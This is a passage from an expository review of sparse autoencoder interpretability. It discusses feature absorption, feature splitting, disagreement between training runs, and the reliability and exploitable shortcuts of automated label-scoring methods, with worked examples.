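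Some dense features may have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe an opposed pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one text, one feature fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer, while in another text the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers think such pairs may act as a slot for whichever topic is current. To test this, they steered towards each feature while the model continued a text, and a language model judged which feature's passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A single label for one of these features would be wrong about most texts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each feature has one general meaning too abstract for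 anyone to have recognised.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", mainly because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is an objection to treating features as complete explanations, but many of them may still be useful. Smith says people continue to find SAEs valuable for exploring models.

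### The feature reflects the data

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE could pick up patterns that the model's own computation does not use, and a thought experiment shows how this could happen. Imagine a model that draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw a picture from those numbers, and nothing in them deals with giraffes as such. An SAE trained on the second half might still learn one feature for giraffes and another for elephants, and a larger dictionary might add one for fat giraffes. The model would draw a unicorn if the fifty numbers were set to suit one, even if it had never seen a unicorn in training, but someone reading the feature labels would conclude that it draws by looking up animals.

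The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to combine properties that the model represents separately. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and every object is a red or blue square or circle. An SAE could learn "blue" and "square" as separate features, and both would be active for a blue square. Or it could learn "blue square" as one feature. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the separate features have a total strength of 2, while the combined feature has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, so the loss favours the combined feature, even though the model's later layers use colour and shape separately.

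The giraffe argument as stated is about misleading labels, since a giraffe feature would be easy to name. It explains puzzling features only where the data has no natural divisions. In an example from Apollo Research, activations lie along a curve, and an SAE might cut it into 500 short segments while later layers use 100 directions placed elsewhere. A reader would then see features with arbitrary boundaries. Puzzling features can also come from by-products of the computation. If a layer uses ten neurons to square a number, its activity has ten dimensions, but later layers may use only the one that carries the answer. Apollo Research expects features learned from the rest to "somewhat-but-not-quite make sense".

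Defenders of SAEs reply that the animal model is a bad stand-in for a language model because it does the same task on every input, and fifty numbers are enough for that task. A language model does a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. An SAE with a limited dictionary doesn't have room for a thousand features for animals and as many again for every other subject, so it may do better to learn the fifty shared numbers. The size of the dictionary therefore matters, because this reason to learn shared numbers disappears as the dictionary grows.

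Researchers tested for this problem by training an SAE on the activity of a version of Pythia-70m, a small language model, with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so any sensible features had to come from the text or the network's design. Most of the features fired on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token, such as "man". Features from the trained model looked much better, so patterns in the text alone can't account for them. The test doesn't settle the giraffe case, though, because the fifty numbers are a product of training.

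### People have no word for it

A label has to be a phrase, and a feature could respond consistently to a category that no short phrase describes. Smith asks why every feature in an AI model should match a simple concept when few people would expect this of a human or insect mind.

Some dense features in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B seemed to follow parts of speech, but categories such as verbs or articles predicted them poorly. Sun and colleagues did better after merging nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group, "meaningful words". For many features, this predictor scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' original list lacked a category that linguists already had a name for, since this group is roughly what they call content words.

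Gurnee and colleagues had a similar experience with line breaks. They first tried to find the mechanism without looking at features, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for the wrong quantities, while the model cleanly represented others, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. That quantity is easy to describe once someone has thought of it. In both cases, the difficulty was more in guessing what the model represented than in finding words for it.

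### Telling the causes apart

Several features that were puzzling at first, including the dense features and the line counters, have become clear with more work. So have the three that Expert 2 in the DECODE study first rejected and later accepted. The experts spent only about a minute on each feature in the final stage, and they would probably have made sense of others with more time.

But spending more time on a feature doesn't always help to explain it. Expert 1 found no concept in the examples for one feature, so they borrowed "careful examination of records" from the machine-written labels. On rereading the examples, the expert found several mismatches and failed the feature. Anyone who studies 20 passages for long enough may also find an explanation that fits them by chance, so an explanation that took a lot of effort needs a test on new passages. Published successes are also a selected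 sample, because researchers write up the features they managed to explain.

Different experiments would support different causes:

| Possible cause | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Poor SAE feature | The feature doesn't reappear in a retrained SAE, and removing it hardly affects the model |
| Too little text | A pattern appears in longer passages or in text closer to the SAE's training data, and holds on new passages |
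| Step in a computation | The feature's strength follows a quantity such as position, and changing it alters the output as that role predicts |
| Structure in the data | The feature reappears after retraining, but later layers respond to other directions |
| No word for the concept | People can pick out new passages that activate the feature, but can't write a description that lets others do so |

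Steering can appear to confirm a wrong label. In the giraffe example, adding the giraffe feature's direction would move all fifty numbers towards their giraffe settings, and the model would draw a giraffe. The label would therefore pass the test even though the model has no giraffe variable. A better experiment would change furriness or tail length separately, or set the numbers for an animal that has no feature, but a researcher would first need to suspect that those numbers exist.

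Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE to deal with noisy features, which is the right remedy if the SAE learned them badly. Retraining wouldn't help with a feature that needs longer passages, and a better SAE might find even more features like the line counters. The DECODE study had no experiments that could distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show how many of its roughly 7,000 noisy features retraining would fix.

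## Labels that fit only part of what a feature does

A feature can show a clear pattern in its activating examples and still have the wrong label. Suppose a feature labelled "legal language" also fires weakly on insurance forms and never on wills. Someone who reads its ten strongest examples, all from contracts and court rulings, would notice neither problem.

### How the sample shapes the label

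Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features to test how much the choice of examples matters. They gave the explainer the strongest examples, a random draw from all activating examples, or an equal number from each of ten groups ranked by activation strength. A scorer then used each label to judge which of 200 passages activated the feature. Of these, 100 did, ten from each strength group, and 100 didn't.

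Labels written from the strongest examples were usually short and specific. They were better at ruling out text where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of its weak activations. The strongest examples for one feature were about buffers, and the label written from them described things that separate or protect other things. When the explainer was given examples from the feature's whole range, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The scorer sorted 93% of passages correctly with the wider label and 74% with the narrow one.

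Another feature had the opposite problem. The explainer's label from the strongest examples was about food, with a mention of leftovers, and scored 89%. Its label from a random draw was about words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession. That could describe almost any English sentence, and it scored 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The test passages came from the feature's whole range, so the food pattern must have been present in most of its weaker activations too, but the explainer missed it in the random draw.

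Paulo and colleagues chose these two features to illustrate the failures, but the typical difference was small. The median score was 74% for labels written from examples across the whole range, with either sampling method, and 72% for labels written from the strongest examples. On one of their other scoring methods, labels from the strongest examples did slightly better. Paulo and colleagues point out that the weakness of narrow labels would not show up if scoring, too, used only the strongest activations.

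The label that seems to fit can also depend on which text researchers examine, and this was known before they used SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The same neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. This also happened with directions that combine many neurons, and an SAE feature is a direction of that kind. It happened partly because each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so the researchers recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

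SAE researchers usually draw examples from large mixed collections, which should reduce this problem. Paulo and colleagues got almost the same median scores with two different collections, but a given feature could still get a different label from each.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure the two ways in which a label and a feature can fail to match. In this invented example, researchers check a feature labelled "legal language" on 10,000 passages:

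| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 80 | 120 |
| Other text | 20 | 9,780 |

The label fits 200 passages, the feature fires on 100, and 80 passages are in both groups. As a predictor of when the feature fires, the label has a precision of 80/200, or 40%, and a recall of 80/100, or 80%.

Many papers instead treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. This feature then detects legal text with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. The F1 score is 0.53 either way. The rest of this section uses precision and recall in this sense, so precision measures what we earlier called specificity, and recall measures what we called sensitivity.

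A person who reads only activating examples sees just the left-hand column, where the label looks good. A test like the one Paulo and colleagues used reveals little more. If the scorer gets 100 passages from each column, the label fits 80 of those on which the feature fires and only about one of those on which it is silent. A scorer that applied the label perfectly would therefore sort about 89% of the passages correctly, even though the feature misses most legal text. The 120 missed passages barely affect the result because they are rare among the 9,900 silent ones. To find them, someone has to collect legal text without using the feature to choose it.

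### Feature absorption

Spelling is convenient for measuring recall, because anyone can list the words that begin with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and recorded the model's activation at that word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the activation. For each letter, they then searched the dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues had released and picked the feature that best matched the probe.

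In one layer-3 dictionary, the best feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" and variants such as "SHORT" fired instead. The model could still spell "short", and a probe could still detect the S in the word's activation.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It can happen when a specific concept always comes with a more general one, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". To see why training rewards it, let p be the model's direction for "starts with S" and c its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation is p for "sand" and p + c for "short". The table compares two SAEs without constant terms, each with one feature for "starts with S" and one for "short".

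| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| S feature, encoder weights | p | p − c |
| S feature, direction | p | p |
| "Short" feature, encoder weights | c | c |
| "Short" feature, direction | c | p + c |
| Strengths on "sand" | S = 1, "short" = 0 | S = 1, "short" = 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | S = 1, "short" = 1 | S = 0, "short" = 1 |
| Total strength on "short" | 2 | 1 |

With absorption, the S feature's strength on "short" is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. The "short" feature fires with strength 1 and adds p + c, which already contains the S direction. Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, but the one with absorption has half the sparsity penalty on "short". If every direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the "short" feature needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

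Absorption can also be partial. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, so that the S feature's encoder weights are p − δc and the direction of the "short" feature is c + δp. The reconstruction stays perfect for every value of δ, and the average total strength of the two features is

(2 − δ) × P("short") + P(other words with S)

where P is the share of tokens. If "short" makes up 1% of tokens and other S words make up 9%, the average falls from 0.11 with no absorption to 0.10 with full absorption. The reconstruction error is zero throughout, so nothing in the loss pushes the other way.

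This proves that absorption lowers the loss within one family of possible SAEs, but not that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only together with another, the feature for the general concept did not fire whenever the specific one was present. When the specific concept occurred with the general one 95% of the time instead of always, the general feature still fired when both were present, but at about two thirds of its usual strength.

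Absorption also improves a TopK SAE's reconstruction, because it frees one of the k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption in a TopK SAE as well.

They also checked that Gemma used the "short" feature to spell "short". They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect of less than 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the feature carried information about the letter as well as the word.

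Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and fewer for two other models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. They also couldn't measure absorption after layer 17, because by then the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

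First letters may be an unusually bad case, though. Every word that begins with S is a strict example of the general concept, and a dictionary has many features for single words. Legal language has vaguer boundaries, and few narrower concepts occur only in legal text. The artificial data suggests that absorption would often be partial for a legal-language feature, so the feature would fire too weakly instead of not at all. Absorption rates also varied widely between letters, so the rate for one letter doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

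The letter features had high precision but low recall when few features were active per token, and the reverse when many were. No SAE matched the probe's F1 score. The average F1 score was best at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number differed between letters.

An accurate label for the S feature would have to list its exceptions, such as "words that begin with S, except 'short'". The explainer can't write this label from activating examples, because the exceptions never appear in them. The Arabic-script feature that missed the prefix "al-" may be a similar case. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about uses such as detecting bias or deception, where the feature needs to fire every time.

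Kim and colleagues based their category of incoherent splitting on absorption. In their pair of features, one for "state" and one for other words that begin with "sta", each looks sensible alone, so a test that examines one feature at a time won't find the problem. The three experts in their study put very few features in this category, but this doesn't mean that absorption is rare, because they looked for it among pairs of similar features and an absorbing feature can be hard to find that way. The "short" feature in Gemma had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Its stronger activation, about five times the S feature's usual level, made up for the low similarity.

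### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Absorption is a harmful form of a more general effect called feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Some splits are easy to understand. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lower-case l. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A label can describe each part accurately, but splitting makes it unclear which dictionary has the right boundaries between features.

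In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Most of their experiments used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

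Researchers tested for completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the new feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rose, the feature mostly repeated something already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest one. One of them fired on "make sure", a phrase that appeared in text the smaller dictionary reconstructed especially badly. Larger dictionaries therefore add concepts that smaller ones missed, as well as splitting existing features.

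The other experiment tested whether features can be divided. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 feature directions in one dictionary and trained a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild them from 2,304 parts. Each feature used about four parts on average. A feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To check whether these divisions made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

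The parts resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues conclude that many features in large dictionaries are combinations, like the "blue square" feature in Apollo Research's example. If so, the label "Albert Einstein" describes the text that activates the feature but leaves out much of its content.

However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. It is also unclear whether GPT-2 represents Einstein as a combination of parts. The model could have one unit for Einstein that points partly towards "scientist" because the two have similar effects on the predicted next word.

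### What changes between training runs

If an SAE found the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by feature directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

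Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the features without a match were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a test similar to the one described above. The closest feature in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words, and its label scored 0.56. Features found in more of the nine dictionaries had better labels on average, but a good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

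These percentages depend on how researchers train the SAE. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. The matching rule also affects the result, because two SAEs could divide the same group of related concepts slightly differently, and a one-to-one match would miss much of what they share. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

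### The case for stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask what an SAE would find if a model did build its representations from a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. Under certain assumptions about the data, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones. Larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. So we should expect some disagreement between dictionaries even if the atoms are real, but many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

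They tested this on two embedding models, using nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, mainly for uses such as search. The table shows the share of features with a match that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column gives results for a repeat run with a different random start, which they did only for Google's Gemini model.

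| Dictionary size | Match in every larger dictionary, Gemini | Match in every larger dictionary, Nemotron | Match in a repeat run, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the features in the dictionary of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which suggests that not every feature keeps splitting into narrower ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The share was never above 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data varies most.

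Peng and colleagues' results for larger dictionaries are closer to those of Paulo and Belrose than the headline figure suggests. With 32,768 features, Peng and colleagues found that 54% had a match in a repeat run. Paulo and Belrose found 42% for a dictionary of the same size on Pythia, using a stricter matching rule. In both studies, agreement fell in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that larger dictionaries include rarer features that the SAE has not yet recovered reliably. In their larger dictionaries, the more common features were much more likely to persist.

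Their theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting or absorption should return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this on single words, using a feature for words that begin with "a". The table shows the feature's recall on words with three different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
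| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the general feature. In the largest, the general and specific features were active together. But the largest dictionary also allowed 128 active features per text, while the two smaller ones allowed only 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 in smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting, which is consistent with the proof that absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

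In small dictionaries, too, some labels described only part of what a feature responded to. One feature in the Gemini dictionary of size 4,096 fired on "transform", but also on electrical transformers and on a question about the robots in the Transformers films. In the dictionary of size 131,072, these meanings had separate features.

Leask and colleagues treat the features of large dictionaries as combinations of those in small ones, while Peng and colleagues do the reverse. Geometry alone can't show who is right, because directions in either dictionary can often be written as sums of directions in the other. Part of the disagreement may come from how many features could be active at once. The average number of active features in the GPT-2 dictionaries stayed close to 43 as their size rose from 3,072 to 98,304, whereas Peng and colleagues raised their limit as the dictionaries grew. They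 argue that a large dictionary with too few active features will keep combining concepts. If so, the "Einstein" feature might look different in a dictionary that allowed more active features.

Nobody has yet shown that the theory holds for the activations inside a language model, which change from token to token and feed into further computation. Peng and colleagues call this the natural next step. The first-letter task would be a good test. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent absorption, but their largest dictionaries had about 65,000 features. In the embedding models, features matched known categories best at sizes of 65,536 and 131,072. Researchers could train larger dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, allow more active features per token, and check whether the S feature fires on "short" without losing precision.

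## What automated interpretability scores measure

Researchers usually judge a large dictionary by its interpretability scores, which measure how well the labels predict where the features fire. They have also taken high scores as evidence that an SAE found features the model learned, which is a much stronger claim.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation in 2023 to score labels for GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the label and predicts a strength p for every token in a set of passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true strengths a:

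r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and p̄ are the average actual and predicted activations. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the scorer only has to predict the pattern of activations, not their scale. The passages usually mix the feature's strongest examples with random text.

Paulo and colleagues proposed two simpler tests. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are right if the feature fired on those tokens and wrong if it didn't. Researchers often report balanced accuracy for both tests:

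balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected)

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Some studies instead report the AUC, the chance that the scorer rates a random true case above a random false one, and guessing gives 0.5 there too.

As an invented example, suppose a feature fires on nouns for court proceedings, and the explainer has labelled it "legal language". A simulation on two very short passages might look like this:

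| Token | True strength | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| court | 4 | 8 |
| dismissed | 0 | 6 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| appeal | 2 | 8 |
| She baked bread for lunch (five tokens) | 0 each | 0 each |

The correlation is 0.80 rather than 1 because the label led the scorer to wrongly predict activity on "dismissed" and equal activity on "court" and "appeal".

For detection, the scorer reads ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't. It accepts all ten activating passages but also two of the others, both wills, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1.0 + 0.8) = 0.90. For fuzzing, it reads the same passages with some words marked. It accepts only seven of the ten correct markings, because words such as "matter" and "motion" don't look legal enough. It rejects all ten incorrect markings, including those in the wills, where the marks fell on "my" and "to", so its balanced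 accuracy is ½ × (0.7 + 1.0) = 0.85.

The simulation score of 0.80 isn't worse than the fuzzing score of 0.85, because guessing scores 0 in simulation and 0.5 in fuzzing. Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the right token, while fuzzing can give a high score to a label that names the right token but leaves out the context. For example, if a feature fires on "the" only in contracts, the label "the word 'the'" will do well at fuzzing, since random marks mostly fall on other words. It will fail at detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

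Some researchers prefer yes-or-no tests, partly because a feature is inactive on almost all text. Most of the variation in its strength is therefore between off and on, so a label that predicts when the feature is active captures most of that variation. The tests are also several times cheaper than simulation.

### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels on 700 passages. The raters chose one of four answers for each passage, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The researchers averaged the ratings for each feature over at least five passages, then calculated the Spearman correlation between these averages and each score. This correlation measures how similarly two methods rank the labels.

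| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal (does the label help a model predict the activating text?) | 0.34 |
| Embedding (is the label numerically similar to the activating text?) | 0.32 |

With 81 labels, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be off by 0.15, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between them and the bottom two is more convincing. Fuzzing may also have an advantage because its question is close to the one the raters answered, which was how well the label described the active tokens. None of the four answers penalised a label for being too broad. A score could therefore agree well with these ratings even if it doesn't penalise an overly broad label, such as "legal language" for a feature that doesn't activate on wills.

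### How much scores change when the test is repeated

If a score describes a feature, it should come out about the same when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

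- the examples, with five random draws of ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label
- the text collection, which was the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

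The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the test changes. If the variance is 0.03 between features and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero if a feature's own scores differ as much as the scores of different features. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first, then Apertus.

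| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |

Simulation and detection scores were robust to paraphrased labels, which suggests that the scorer responded to the label's meaning. Fuzzing scores were not robust to paraphrasing, even though they agreed best with human raters. All the scores were unreliable when the examples changed.

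Drawing new examples changes the test passages and also makes the explainer write a new label, so either could cause the low values in the top row. Results for one feature suggest the passages were the cause, because its five labels were nearly identical but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score stayed at 0.65. This was the most striking case in the study, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

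The simulation results need caution because the average score for Pythia was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. With more than 200 features, independent random variation should mostly average out, so something seems to have shifted the scores of a whole draw together. The prompt printed in the paper also calls for one strength per passage, while standard simulation uses one per token, so scores from the standard method may be more stable than these.

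The detection tests were small, with about ten activating passages and ten silent ones per label. With so few, the score of an imperfect label depends heavily on which passages happen to be drawn. Paulo and colleagues used 200 in their main comparisons. Averaging over m independent draws should raise the reliability to

ICCₘ = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

For Pythia, detection would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75, and fuzzing about 6. Taking more draws is therefore a simple way to fix part of the problem, though it multiplies the computation needed for scoring.

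Unstable scores matter most to someone who wants to pick out the best features. With new examples, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists would. Averages can hide this instability, as Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four text collections while individual features changed rank. Paulo and colleagues also found almost the same median scores on two text collections, which is consistent with this.

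Changing the text collection differs from the other changes because a feature may really behave differently on different text. A feature that fires on legal terms in web pages may have nothing similar to fire on in computer code, and a lower score there would be correct. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Their top-ten lists overlapped slightly less than chance would predict. However, two random lists of ten from about 190 features share only half a feature on average, so this comparison can't distinguish a weak relationship from none.

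The study's main conclusion is that scoring choices explain more variance than SAE design. The researchers compared three designs: the standard one, BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). For simulation on Pythia, new examples accounted for 50% of the variance (59% in the paper's main text), the text collection for 38% and the design for 2%. The largest share for design was 15%, for detection on Apertus.

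These shares add up to about 100% across the five sources, so they leave out real differences between features and don't measure how much of a score is noise. They are also rough, since the researchers had only two explainers and three designs. These designs may be about equally interpretable, so the small share for design doesn't show that the scores would miss a large difference. Human raters in *Jumping Ahead* also found little difference between the designs they saw.

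Scores from different papers are hard to compare. If one team reports 0.80 and another 0.76, the gap could easily come from different examples or text. A comparison of two dictionaries is more reliable when one team tests both with the same procedure, but the team should still repeat the test with new examples. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5.

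### Scores that a rule can earn without reading the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for a flaw that repeating a test can't reveal because it is present every time. The paper examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. Chen asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests if it used information about how the test was built but not the label.

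In a typical test, 20 passages activate the feature and five don't. In an activating passage, the software marks only tokens where the feature's activation is at least 30% of its peak in that passage. In a silent passage, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so the silent passages usually get more marks. On GPT-2 features, they had 3.6 marks on average, against 1.9 for the activating passages.

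A rule can therefore answer "no" whenever a passage has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. In one stored test, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so this rule classified all 25 correctly. Over 500 random GPT-2 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models given the labels. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. The same software reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 tests.

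This comparison favours the rule, because Chen supplied it with n. The language models received one passage at a time, without n. Another rule needs only the unlabelled marks in a test. It finds the largest number of marks on any passage and answers "yes" to every passage with fewer. This rule scored 0.905 on the original features, but Chen had found it by exploring the same data. Chen then fixed the rule and the analysis before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of Gemma features, the rule scored 0.837 against 0.794, but the margin of error was wide enough that either could be ahead.

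The rule that counts marks outscored the language models, but that doesn't prove they counted marks too. Chen tested whether they did by giving the silent passages the same pattern of marks as the activating ones. The rule's score fell to 0.499, about chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two scorers behind the stored results, scored 0.861 before the change and almost exactly the same after it, so it was not counting marks. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a related clue. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, although those passages may have been harder.

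In simulation, too, a predictor can score well without using the label. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the feature peaks on the middle token. Always predicting activity there and nowhere else would give an average correlation of 0.73. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored only 0.48 on passages of this kind using the labels.

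Simulation scores can also hide where the credit comes from. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true strengths that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The first term is credit for finding the right tokens within passages, and the second is credit for finding the right passages.

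For 400 neurons in OpenAI's 2023 data, Chen used a neuron's true average activation over each passage as the prediction for every token in it. These predictions scored 0.29 without any information about individual tokens, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.16. A score of 0.16 on such data therefore needn't reflect any ability to identify which tokens activate a neuron, although 0.29 isn't a fair target because no label could supply the exact averages.

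Chen removed the clue about position by cutting new passages at random points, so that the peak could be anywhere. Guessing that the peak was at the middle token then scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels taken from other features, and most of its score came from within passages. Simulation can therefore measure how well a label fits, as long as the peak's position can't be guessed from how the passages were cut.

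Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, and if the score with a shuffled label does not beat that rule. The first requirement is strict, since Llama failed it on the stored tests even though its answers didn't depend on the number of marks. It is still sensible for researchers who train a scorer, because training could teach a model to use the shortcut.

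None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored and new passages, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The planned test did not show that the shortcut had changed the order, but the test was weak. In all 200 trials, it missed a similar clue that Chen had planted in the data. More reassuringly, removing the marking clue barely changed the gap between two Gemma dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues had compared.

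### Random networks and partly random dictionaries

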